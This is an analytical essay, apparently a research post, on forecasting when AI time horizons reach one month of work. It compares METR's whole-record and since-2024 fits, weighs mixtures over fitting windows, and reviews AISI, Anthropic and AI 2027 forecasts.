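The earliest measurements in the record are makeshift. GPT-2 could not run in METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues scored it zero on every longer task. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct instead and plotted them at the older models' release dates. OpenAI advertises these substitutes as equivalent in performance. Some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice questions with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and the logistic curve does not adjust for guessing.

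Kwa replies that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, and the refit supports him. The whole-record doubling time is about 180 days with a half-second horizon and about 201 days with a three-second one. Even a tenfold error in either direction moves it only to between 170 and 230 days.

An error common to all the early models would matter more. For SWAA, METR timed its own employees on a single step, so those times don't include learning the context. On HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead probably inflates GPT-4's horizon relative to GPT-2's, and has less effect on models that can do tasks of several hours. Removing it would make the fitted line flatter before 2023 and steeper afterwards, so the difference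 in timing methods may be hiding a change in the trend.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR Paper*, a LessWrong post by someone who contributed an HCAST task, shows how much the result depends on the short tasks. With only fully private tasks and SWAA, the doubling time was about eight months, with large error bars. Without SWAA and RE-Bench, the 2024–2025 trend gave an 80% interval of early 2026 to mid-2047 for the date when AI reaches a one-month time horizon. This sensitivity is a problem for the whole-record fit, but equally for a forecast based on recent models alone.

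### A good fit can hide a bend

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential partly because it explained at least 96% of the variance in the logarithms of the horizons. But a high R² over six years is weak evidence about the growth rate in the last two. If 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, kept their real release dates but had horizons that doubled exactly every 210 days until the end of 2023 and every 105 days after that, a single straight line through the logarithms of those horizons would still have an R² of 0.97.

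The early models are so far from the rest, in both date and horizon, that any steadily rising line through the data explains most of the variance. Evidence of a bend would come from the pattern of deviations from the line. METR's 2025 data contained a hint of a bend, since o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

In the invented example, the fitted doubling time is about 164 days, which is wrong for both periods. At that rate, the five doublings from Opus 4.5 to the one-month threshold would take 820 days. They would take 525 days at the true current rate, so the forecast is almost ten months too late.

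## The case for fitting only recent models

Forecasters who drop the older models argue that the training methods driving AI progress have changed. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word of a text. Since 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to act over many steps. Reasoning models such as o1 also work through a problem at length before they answer. If reinforcement learning now drives progress, the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is little help in predicting the gain from GPT-5 to its successors.

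*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, explains why such training should affect time horizons in particular. It says developers used to train models almost entirely on very short tasks, which are cheap to run and easy to grade, so models got hardly any practice at carrying out a plan over hours. Few people worked on this problem in 2020, but companies now work on it directly. Kwa and colleagues add that this later training may lengthen horizons more per unit of compute than the initial training on text does.

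Transcripts of failed attempts fit this account. Kwa and colleagues categorized 31 failures from a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. Recovering from mistakes matters much more in a two-hour task than in a ten-second one, so a model that learns to do it should gain most on long tasks. But some of o1's advantage may come from the different scaffold METR ran it in, which had the model propose six possible actions at each step and score them before carrying one out.

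### How the evidence grew

When METR first published its results in March 2025, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run trend line, but the gap was hard to tell from noise. o3, released later, had a horizon almost twice what the trend predicted for its release date. Kwa and colleagues calculated a probability of only 0.006 that a model following the long-run trend would land that far from the line. The result held when they gave partial credit instead of counting each attempt as a success or failure.

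That probability applies to a model picked in advance. With 12 frontier models in the paper, the chance that at least one would stand out this much is about 7%. But o3 was the newest, and a faster trend would show up in the newest models first, so the right probability is somewhere between the two. The recent window still had only seven frontier models.

Models released later give a better test, because nobody could have chosen the window to suit them. Tracing the 2025 paper's long-run line back from its mid-2029 crossing date gives horizons of about 85 minutes at GPT-5's release, two hours at Claude Opus 4.5's and 2.6 hours at Claude Opus 4.6's. METR measured 138 minutes for GPT-5 and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original suite, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on the new one. The measured horizons were roughly 1.6, 2.4 and 4.6 times as long as the line implied, compared with 1.9 times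 for the earlier o3.

Those ratios rose, which suggests a steeper slope, though the rise depends on the last two models. If reinforcement learning had lifted horizons once and growth had then returned to its old rate, the ratios would have stayed about level. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and he concludes that the latest acceleration could be a statistical artifact. But even five hours is nearly twice the line's value.

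METR's January 2026 revision then shortened the doubling time in the recent fit to 89 days. The new suite has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, so it measures the best models more precisely. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR remeasured fewer than half of its models, so the recent fit uses only nine frontier models from 2024 onwards. METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the change in slope may come from the tasks rather than the models.

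### Do other tasks show the same pace?

Recent growth was also fast on tasks from outside METR's set, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect METR's choice of tasks. Kwa and colleagues computed time horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects such as Django. They used published results for six models from late 2023 to the end of 2024, and the time estimates that come with the benchmark. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

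Kwa and colleagues distrust that slope because the benchmark's time estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code. They used a value of 3.9 minutes for issues labelled as under 15 minutes. When they had contractors fix four of these issues, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. On two issues labelled as one to four hours, the contractors' times roughly matched the label.

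The error is big enough to explain nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1, the horizon rose from 1.2 to 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, or 5.4 doublings. On METR's tasks it rose from 8.6 to 39 minutes, or 2.2 doublings. Easy issues that take eight times as long as their label make the weaker model's horizon about three doublings too short, and the gap between the benchmarks is 3.2 doublings. Four issues are a very small sample for estimating this correction, but SWE-bench Verified is still not good evidence for a 70-day doubling time.

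The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a better-designed series. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system, for example by reverse engineering a program. Over a third of the task times come from timing security experts, and the rest are expert estimates. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

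In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, that estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. The token cap probably makes growth look slower than it is, since recent models gain the most from a higher cap.

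AISI's revision of the doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months is hard to interpret. AISI gives a start date for the newer fit but not for the older one, so part of the change may come from a later starting point. Its suite also has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

A third series does compare two windows on the same tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to offensive hacking, with ten security professionals taking part. The horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Each rate is slower than METR's corresponding one, but the recent rate is again much faster than the long-run rate.

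These results make it unlikely that METR's choice of tasks produced the faster growth. They are weaker evidence against chance variation among the models, because all the series test largely the same models from the same few companies.

### Who has moved to four months

AISI also fitted METR's data itself, using the 80% horizons of frontier models from o1-preview onwards, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete had been doubling "roughly every four months", after previously doubling every seven.

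Anthropic relies on METR's measurements, so its statement isn't separate evidence. Anthropic illustrates the trend with the time horizons of three of its own models: four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. By those numbers, the doubling time rose from 2.6 months in the first year to 3.8 in the second, which means growth slowed. Most of that slowdown comes from the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's January table lists that model at 60 minutes, and with that figure the doubling time is about three months in both years.

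Some forecasters moved toward fitting only recent models because their own predictions failed, as one METR employee describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In early 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. By then, in February, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, already most of the way to the year-end figure.

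A four-month doubling time falls between METR's since-2024 and since-2023 fits. If horizons double every four months starting from Opus 4.5, they reach the one-month threshold in July 2027. That is a year earlier than with the whole-record fit and more than five months later than with METR's since-2024 fit.

### Could AI research by AI keep the pace up?

If reinforcement learning gave only a one-time boost, something else has to drive progress for the recent rate to last. The main candidate is AI that writes code and runs experiments, which speeds up the research that produces the next models, and those models speed it up further.

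Anthropic published evidence for this in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

METR got much smaller gains when it gave AI agents a similar problem that people had already worked on for two years. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, and they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated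 that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain. So AI models can find large savings in code that nobody has optimised much, but only small ones in code that experts have already worked hard to optimise. How much they speed up AI development depends on how much of the work at a leading company involves code that nobody has optimised much.

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that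 faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

In the compute model discussed earlier, horizon growth is proportional to g(C) + g(A), the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms. Suppose the index follows the same rule and the two terms used to contribute equally. If g(C) has not changed, algorithms must now improve 2.8 times as fast as before to make overall growth 1.9 times as fast. METR is therefore making a large claim about research. If it is right, the software-only speed-up that Whitfill and his co-authors left out of their model already matters, and the slowdown they projected becomes less likely.

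METR's estimate is fragile, however. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The 1.4 figure is probably more relevant to time horizons, because METR's trend runs through models from several companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any speed-up since.

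Reactions in November 2026 conflicted. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, about twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

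METR and Naam can both be right, because METR's index consists of tasks that are easy to check and Naam is looking at messier work. The index is the closer measure for forecasting when AI models will reach a one-month horizon on METR's kind of task, while Naam's data matter more for what such a model could do in a workplace. As for whether the pace will last, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding.

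### Few models and a start date picked by eye

Nine frontier models provide fewer than nine independent observations, because most come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company reuses its training methods. If one company finds a good training method in 2024, the time horizons of several of its models rise together. AISI's check, which leaves out one model at a time, can't detect this because the related models stay in the fit. This justifies a wider interval around a doubling time estimated from recent models, but it doesn't make the slope fitted to the whole record any more likely to be the current one.

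The start date is a weaker part of the case. "Since 2024" is a round date that METR reported after seeing the graph. A forecaster who accepts the argument that training changed could instead take the date from the history of training and start with o1-preview in September 2024, as AISI did with METR's data. This protects the forecaster from the charge of choosing the start date that gives the steepest line.

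But fast growth seems to have begun before reasoning models arrived. On METR's original suite, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9 minutes in May 2024, and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 29 minutes that October. Neither was a reasoning model, yet the horizon doubled about every 98 days between them. Perhaps developers were already training models to act over many steps, which they say little about in public. Or something else was speeding up progress, and nobody knows whether it still is. Two models with wide confidence intervals are too little evidence to settle this, but they do show that the argument from training doesn't pick out a single start date. Formal tests are needed to determine whether the data contain a break at all.

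### Training on tasks like METR's

AI companies put a lot of effort into coding and cybersecurity, which are also what METR and AISI test. Recent horizons might therefore have grown faster than AI ability in general. Opus 4.6's horizon drops to about seven hours when the publicly available tasks are excluded, which gives this some support. Seven hours is still 2.7 times what the 2025 line gives for the model's release date, so familiarity with public tasks explains only part of the excess over that line.

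Kwa and colleagues looked for a similar problem by scoring their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource that the model can waste. Models did worse on the messier tasks. But on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. None of the tasks was very messy, though. The highest score was 8 out of 16, while the researchers rated writing a good research paper at between 9 and 15.

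Training on similar tasks is also a smaller problem for a forecast than it seems. If companies keep training on software tasks, horizons on those tasks will keep benefiting, and a recent fit includes that effect while a fit since 2019 dilutes it. It becomes a problem when a forecaster treats the crossing date as the date when AI can do a month of any kind of work.

### Why not an even shorter window?

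If newer models are always the better guide, a forecaster can keep shortening the window. In the personal newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, Akimov fitted frontier models up to February 2026 and got doubling times of 100 days since 2024 and 45.5 days for the last six months. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Claude Mythos Preview, shortens the window to the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It converts the jump in their capability scores into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, or one every three weeks. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon, the 45.5-day rate reaches the one-month threshold in late July 2026, and the three-week rate reaches it in late April.

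Noise puts a limit on this. If frontier models come out at a steady rate of r per day, a window of T days contains about rT of them, and the sum in the slope's standard error is

Σ(d − d̄)² ≈ rT³/12

The slope's standard error is therefore proportional to T to the power −3/2, where T is the length of the window. Halving the window makes the slope 2.8 times as noisy, and cutting it from two years to six months makes it eight times as noisy. Akimov's six-month fit covers about four doublings, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6, the longest horizon in that fit, is 3.7 doublings wide. A slope fitted to so short a window depends mostly on one or two models.

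This shows why a six-month window is too short, but it can't show that two years is right. If growth is superexponential, as the AI Futures Project thinks possible, the trend keeps steepening. Each shorter window then gives a faster rate, but even the fastest is too slow for the years ahead.

METR's assessment of Anthropic makes the problem more pressing for anyone who relies on the changed-training argument, which starts the fit in 2024 because developers changed how they build models around then. If AI assistance has changed the process again since October 2025, they should by the same reasoning also drop the models from 2024 and most of 2025. For now, they can fairly reply that the evidence for a second change comes mainly from inside one company. The blogger Zvi believes the acceleration is real, but grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking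 only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate.

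## The case for weighting several windows

A forecaster who finds both cases partly convincing doesn't have to choose between them. They can keep both fits, give each a probability of being the right guide to the next few years, and combine the forecasts in those proportions. This is a mixture over windows:

p(T) = Σ w_k p_k(T)

Here T is the crossing date, p_k is the distribution of crossing dates from window k, and w_k is that window's weight. The weights are probabilities, so they add up to one.

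To compute the mixture, a forecaster can work by simulation:

1. Choose the windows, such as "since 2019" and "since 2024", and a weight for each.
2. Make a log-linear fit in each window.
3. Bootstrap each fit a few thousand times and record the crossing dates, which gives a list of dates for each window.
4. Draw a window at random according to the weights, then draw a date at random from that window's list.
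5. Repeat step 4 many times. The dates drawn are the forecast.

With a short window, some bootstrap draws may give a flat or falling line that never reaches the threshold. The forecaster should count these draws as "never", because throwing them out makes the forecast too early. The mean arrival date then no longer exists, but the median and other percentiles usually do.

The windows overlap. Claude Opus 4.5 is in both fits, so an error in its horizon moves both dates. The resulting correlation doesn't affect the mixture, because each draw in step 4 uses only one window and the mixture therefore depends only on each window's own list of dates.

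Statisticians use a similar name, "finite mixture of regressions", for a different method. It assumes that each data point belongs to one of several hidden groups, each with its own line:

p(y | d) = Σ π_k N(y; a_k + b_k·d, s_k²)

N is the normal density with the given mean and variance, and π_k is the share of data points in group k. An algorithm estimates the lines and the shares together. With time horizon data, it might put GPT-4 on a slow line and o3 on a fast one. A share of 0.6 for the fast line would mean that about 60% of past models lie on it, not that future models have a 60% probability of doing so. In a mixture over windows, by contrast, o3 is in every fit whose window includes its release date, and the weights are the forecaster's beliefs about the future.

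### Two sources of spread

Suppose the dates from window k have mean μ_k and variance σ_k². The mean of the mixture is μ̄ = Σ w_k μ_k. The average of T² within window k is σ_k² + μ_k², so the variance of the mixture is

Var(T) = Σ w_k(σ_k² + μ_k²) − μ̄²

Because Σ w_k μ_k² − μ̄² equals Σ w_k(μ_k − μ̄)², this becomes

Var(T) = Σ w_k(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ̄)²)

METR's bootstrap estimates the σ_k² part, which is the uncertainty within each window. The other part comes from disagreement between windows, which better measurement may not reduce.

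With two windows and weights w and 1 − w, the disagreement between their means adds w(1 − w)(μ₁ − μ₂)² to the variance. The factor w(1 − w) is 0.25 at equal weights and 0.24 when the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. So two forecasters who give both windows substantial weight will have almost the same overall uncertainty, even if they disagree about which window is more likely to be right.

### An example with two windows

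The whole-record fit reaches the one-month threshold 976 days after the release of Opus 4.5, and the since-2024 fit reaches it after 440 days. We assume that both dates are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 150 and 80 days respectively.

The 150 days are close to what METR's intervals imply. The interval for Opus 4.5's horizon corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings, or 105 days at the whole-record rate. The interval for the whole-record doubling time on the original suite contributes about 77 days over five doublings. If the two errors are independent, they combine to 130 days. METR gave no interval for the since-2024 fit, so the 80 days are a guess. Real distributions would have a longer tail on the late side, because the wait is proportional to 1/b.

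With equal weights, the mean is 708 days and the standard deviation is 294. The difference between the windows accounts for 83% of the variance, so the standard deviation would still be 268 days if METR could measure everything perfectly and the two lines stayed where they are.

The mixture's median is 626 days, in mid-August 2027, but the crossing is unlikely to fall near it. The median is 2.3 standard deviations later than the recent fit's date and 2.3 earlier than the whole-record fit's. The mixture gives only a 3% chance that the crossing falls within the 100 days centred on the median, compared with 23% for the 100 days around the recent fit's date and 13% for those around the whole-record fit's.

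The median is also very sensitive to the weights:

| Weight on the recent fit | Mean (days) | Median (days) | 80% interval (days) | Crossed by end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 762 | 831 | 386–1,121 | 13% | 45% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 708 | 626 | 373–1,102 | 16% | 54% | 93% |
| 0.6 | 654 | 517 | 363–1,077 | 19% | 63% | 94% |

Raising the recent fit's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the median 314 days earlier, from early March 2028 to late April 2027. The mean moves by 107 days and the ends of the 80% interval by less than 50. Nearly all the probability is in two clumps, and the median jumps from the later clump to the earlier one when the earlier one holds more than half the probability. Few people could justify choosing 0.6 over 0.4, so a forecaster who publishes only the median is claiming more precision than they have.

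The probability of a crossing by a given date is much less sensitive to the weights than the median is. It is a weighted average of the windows' probabilities, so changing a weight by 0.2 can't change it by more than 20 percentage points. A forecaster should therefore publish the probabilities for several dates, an 80% interval, and the weights together with each window's date. Readers who prefer other weights can then recalculate the forecast. If a reader wants a median, the forecaster can give it for a range of weights.

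For people who need to prepare for an early crossing, the exact weight matters even less, as long as the recent fit gets some. The whole-record fit alone gives a 2.5% chance of a crossing within 682 days of Opus 4.5's release. Giving the recent fit a weight of 10% shortens that period to 386 days, and raising the weight to 50% shortens it by only another 78 days.

A mixture also protects the forecaster from a very bad miss, because it gives every date at least w_k times the probability that window k alone would. With equal weights, it therefore gives the true date at least half the probability that the better window alone would. Choosing only the worse window can lower that probability much further. If the crossing comes at 440 days, the whole-record fit alone will have given that date less than a five-hundredth of the probability that the mixture gave it.

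### Is the gap in the middle real?

The probability between the two dates is low partly because the forecast uses only two windows. METR's since-2023 fit reaches the threshold between those dates, after 650 days, and METR's intervals imply a standard deviation of about 100 days. With equal weights on all three windows, the median is 648 days, and the chance of a crossing within the 100 days around it rises from 3% to 14%. Moving 0.2 of weight from the whole record to the since-2024 fit then shifts the median by 134 days, compared with 314 with two windows.

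This is a better forecast if the forecaster thinks growth could well continue at one doubling every 131 days. But a smoother curve isn't a good enough reason to add a window. With equal weights, the choice of windows determines the forecast. Someone who lists the whole record once and adds windows starting in January 2024, September 2024 and January 2025 has given three quarters of the weight to recent growth, perhaps without meaning to.

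Adding more windows does not account for future changes of pace, because every fit extends a single straight line. *METR Time Horizons* predicts fast growth followed by a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If horizons doubled every 88.6 days until July 2026 and every 196.5 days after that, they would reach the one-month threshold after 710 days, in early November 2027. The two-window mixture contains both growth rates, but it gives only a 3% chance that horizons reach the threshold in the 100 days around that date. A forecaster who believes this scenario should add it to the mixture as a component with its own weight, and do the same for a scenario in which growth stops.

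### Averaging the slopes instead

Averaging the fits directly gives a result that depends on whether one averages doubling times or growth rates. With equal weights, doubling times of 196.5 and 88.6 days average to 143 days. It is equally reasonable to average the growth rates, in doublings per day, and convert the result back to a doubling time, which gives 122 days. The resulting waits are 708 and 607 days, more than three months apart, although both calculations use the same fits and weights.

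The forecaster should average the growth rates if each rate will hold for the same amount of time, and average the doubling times if each will hold for the same number of doublings. Both averages assume that growth over the whole period will be somewhere between the two fits. In a mixture, the forecaster instead thinks one of the fits is right but doesn't know which.

Averaging the two crossing dates also gives a much narrower forecast than the mixture. Its standard deviation is 85 days if the errors in the two dates are independent and 115 if they are perfectly correlated, compared with 294 for the mixture. Even 115 days is less than the 150 days of the whole-record fit, so averaging two conflicting forecasts produces more confidence than using that fit alone. The chance of a crossing by the end of 2026 is 16% in the mixture but less than half a percent with averaging.

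Averaging the horizons themselves causes a different problem, because almost all of the average comes from the faster fit. By the end of 2027, the whole-record rate raises Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to about 80 hours, and the since-2024 rate raises it to about 2,150 hours. The average is 1,116 hours, or nearly seven months of work, although the equal-weight mixture gives only a 54% chance that horizons will have passed one month by then. Percentiles are safer than means for forecasting the horizon on a fixed date, too.

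### Compromise values in published forecasts

No prominent forecast seems to state a weight for each fitting window. Kwa and colleagues reported the dates from the long and short trends separately, which leaves readers to weight them.

METR used a single growth rate in its evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To estimate how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months, METR bootstrapped the growth rate of OpenAI's models together with the new model's horizon, and moved the starting date back in case OpenAI was using similar models before the release. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR said it wanted to consider a wider range of uncertainties in future. A mixture over windows would be one way to do this.

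In the same report, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends and within the 95% intervals of both. A new model can easily be compatible with both windows, so a forecaster who waits for the next result may still not know which to use and might need to weight both.

Other forecasters have chosen a single doubling time between those from different windows. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years, compared with 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He expected this because progress would probably continue at about its average pace of the previous two years. He also thought that o3 might have been a one-time bump, with growth since then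 closer to the historical rate. He gave no formula, but averaging the three growth rates equally happens to give 171 days.

Greenblatt didn't treat the 170-day doubling time as certain. At that rate, he expected a one-month horizon at 80% reliability in about four years, but he gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by the start of 2028, which would require doublings every 96 days. He also gave a 10% or 15% chance that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as the 170-day trend. He thought Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put that chance at more like 35%.

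That disagreement can be written as a mixture. Suppose both men took four years as the slow case and two years as the fast one. With weights of 12.5% and 35% on the fast case, their mean forecasts would be only about five months apart. But Kokotajlo would give the two-year case nearly three times as much probability, so comparing the means would hide most of their disagreement.

The AI Futures Project used a median doubling time of 5.5 months in its December 2025 model and cut it to between 4 and 4.5 months in April 2026. Starting from Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives a crossing date in early March 2028. The revised range gives late July to early October 2027, which falls in the gap between the two peaks of the two-window mixture. That range is 122 to 137 days, about the same as the equal-weight average of METR's since-2019 and since-2024 fits.

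A compromise value is less of a problem when it comes with a wide distribution. In *Timelines Forecast*, the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) considered doubling times of 7 months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. They weighed these by judgement and chose a median of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. Both of METR's trends, 7 and 3.5 months, fall well inside that interval, and a lognormal distribution with the same interval puts about half of its probability between them.

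Such a distribution is also a mixture, but over a continuous range of slopes instead of two or three. It suits someone who thinks part of the recent speed-up will last, because it makes intermediate rates the most likely. But the forecaster never has to say how probable a return to the old trend is, so readers can't tell which judgement produced the 4.5 months.

### *AI 2027*'s mixture of growth curves

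Lifland and Jurkovic published weights for the shape of future growth instead of the fitting window. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to subexponential growth. Jurkovic chose 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential case, 10% more.

The forecast was for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, cheaply enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast. The simulation starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. It draws a doubling time, a growth curve and the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, then adjusts for AI speeding up research, for cost and speed, and for unreleased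 models.

The growth curve matters so much because the required horizon is so long. Lifland's median for that horizon is ten working years, because he thinks METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real projects hard. Reaching it from 15 minutes takes 16.3 doublings. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and no other adjustments, that takes 73 months under exponential growth, 37 under superexponential growth and 168 under subexponential growth.

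The superexponential curve has an awkward property. If T₀ is the first doubling time, n doublings take

T₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10·T₀·(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This never exceeds 10·T₀, or 45 months, however large n gets, so a horizon extrapolated from March 2025 becomes infinite in December 2028. A model that started with a horizon of one millisecond would reach ten years in 44 months, only seven months later than one that started with 15 minutes.

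This is why critics say that the weight on superexponential growth largely determines the early half of the forecast. The measured horizon, which is supposed to anchor the forecast to data, has little effect on that half. With the required horizon held at ten years and the other adjustments left out, the superexponential curve accounts for about 72% of the probability before the median. Neither the 45% weight nor the 10% speed-up per doubling was fitted to data.

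Lifland and Jurkovic also use the same few models twice. They use the 3.5-month doubling time since 2024 both to shorten their estimate of the current doubling time and as evidence that growth is superexponential. Yet their simulation draws the doubling time from the same range for every growth curve. The current doubling time should be close to 3.5 months if growth is superexponential, but closer to seven months if growth has been exponential all along, because the fast recent figure would then be mostly noise. A mixture over windows avoids this problem because each slope comes from its own fit.

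The blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, and Lifland changed it in May 2025 after receiving feedback. He replaced the fixed weight with a probability of superexponential growth that starts at 25% and rises as horizons get longer, and he made the 10% uncertain. In response to the point about the starting horizon, he argues that someone who starts the simulation from a much shorter horizon should also lower the probability that growth is already superexponential. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but it confirms that the forecaster has to judge the shape of the curve because the data don't determine it.

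Lifland's tests suggest that the weight mattered less in the full model than in the simplified version above. His changes together moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. Changing how superexponential growth begins added about five months, and making the 10% uncertain added one. The largest part, 13 months, came from modeling diminishing returns in AI research better. But the five months probably understate the effect of simply lowering the weight, because the new probability is lower than the old one at short horizons and higher at long ones.

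The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that some of the criticisms were useful in building the next version. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), the improvements in that version moved the median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, mainly through better modelling of how AI speeds up research. New evidence since April had changed the group's views less. Lifland and Jurkovic have since added a disclaimer that their forecast relies heavily on intuition, which they consider unavoidable because the evidence is too thin to extrapolate conclusively.

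The AI Futures forecasters and their critics agree on more than their dispute suggests. In his note for METR (2026), Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for horizons eventually growing superexponentially, since an AI system that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. He objects that the AI Futures forecast depends heavily on how superexponential the growth is, and there is little data on that. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves doubt that METR's measure could ever reach infinity, because it counts an AI model's successes without comparing them to a human's. If success rates keep falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite.

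For the shorter extrapolation to one month of work, the shape of the growth curve matters much less than the fitting window. Opus 4.5's time horizon is five doublings short of that threshold, and the two windows give dates 536 days apart. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the since-2024 date would come 79 days earlier and the whole-record date 175 days earlier. A forecaster interested in the one-month threshold should therefore settle the window weights first, and worry about superexponential growth when the target is years of work.

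## Did the trend change in 2024?

METR's since-2024 fit is more than twice as steep as its whole-record fit. Noise could explain that, or a break, or growth that has been speeding up all along. With y for the logarithm of the time horizon and t for the release date, the three descriptions are:

- one line, y = a + bt, with recent models above it by chance
- a break, y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − t₀), where the slope rises from b to b + c on the date t₀ and then stays there
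- a smooth curve, y = a + bt + ct², where the slope rises a little every day, so growth is superexponential

The longest window suits a trend that is a single line, and a window starting at t₀ suits a trend that broke there. If the trend is a curve, a line fitted to any window has an out-of-date slope, because the trend's slope keeps changing.

### A curve also makes short windows steeper

It is tempting to read the different slopes as proof of a break, but a curve produces them too. Suppose models come out evenly between the dates s and T and lie exactly on the quadratic. The least-squares line through them has the slope

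b + c(s + T)

which is the curve's own slope halfway through the window. Starting the window later raises s, so the line gets steeper, although nothing special happened on any date. The curve's slope at the end of the window is b + 2cT, so a line fitted to a window of length L is too flat by cL even on its last day.

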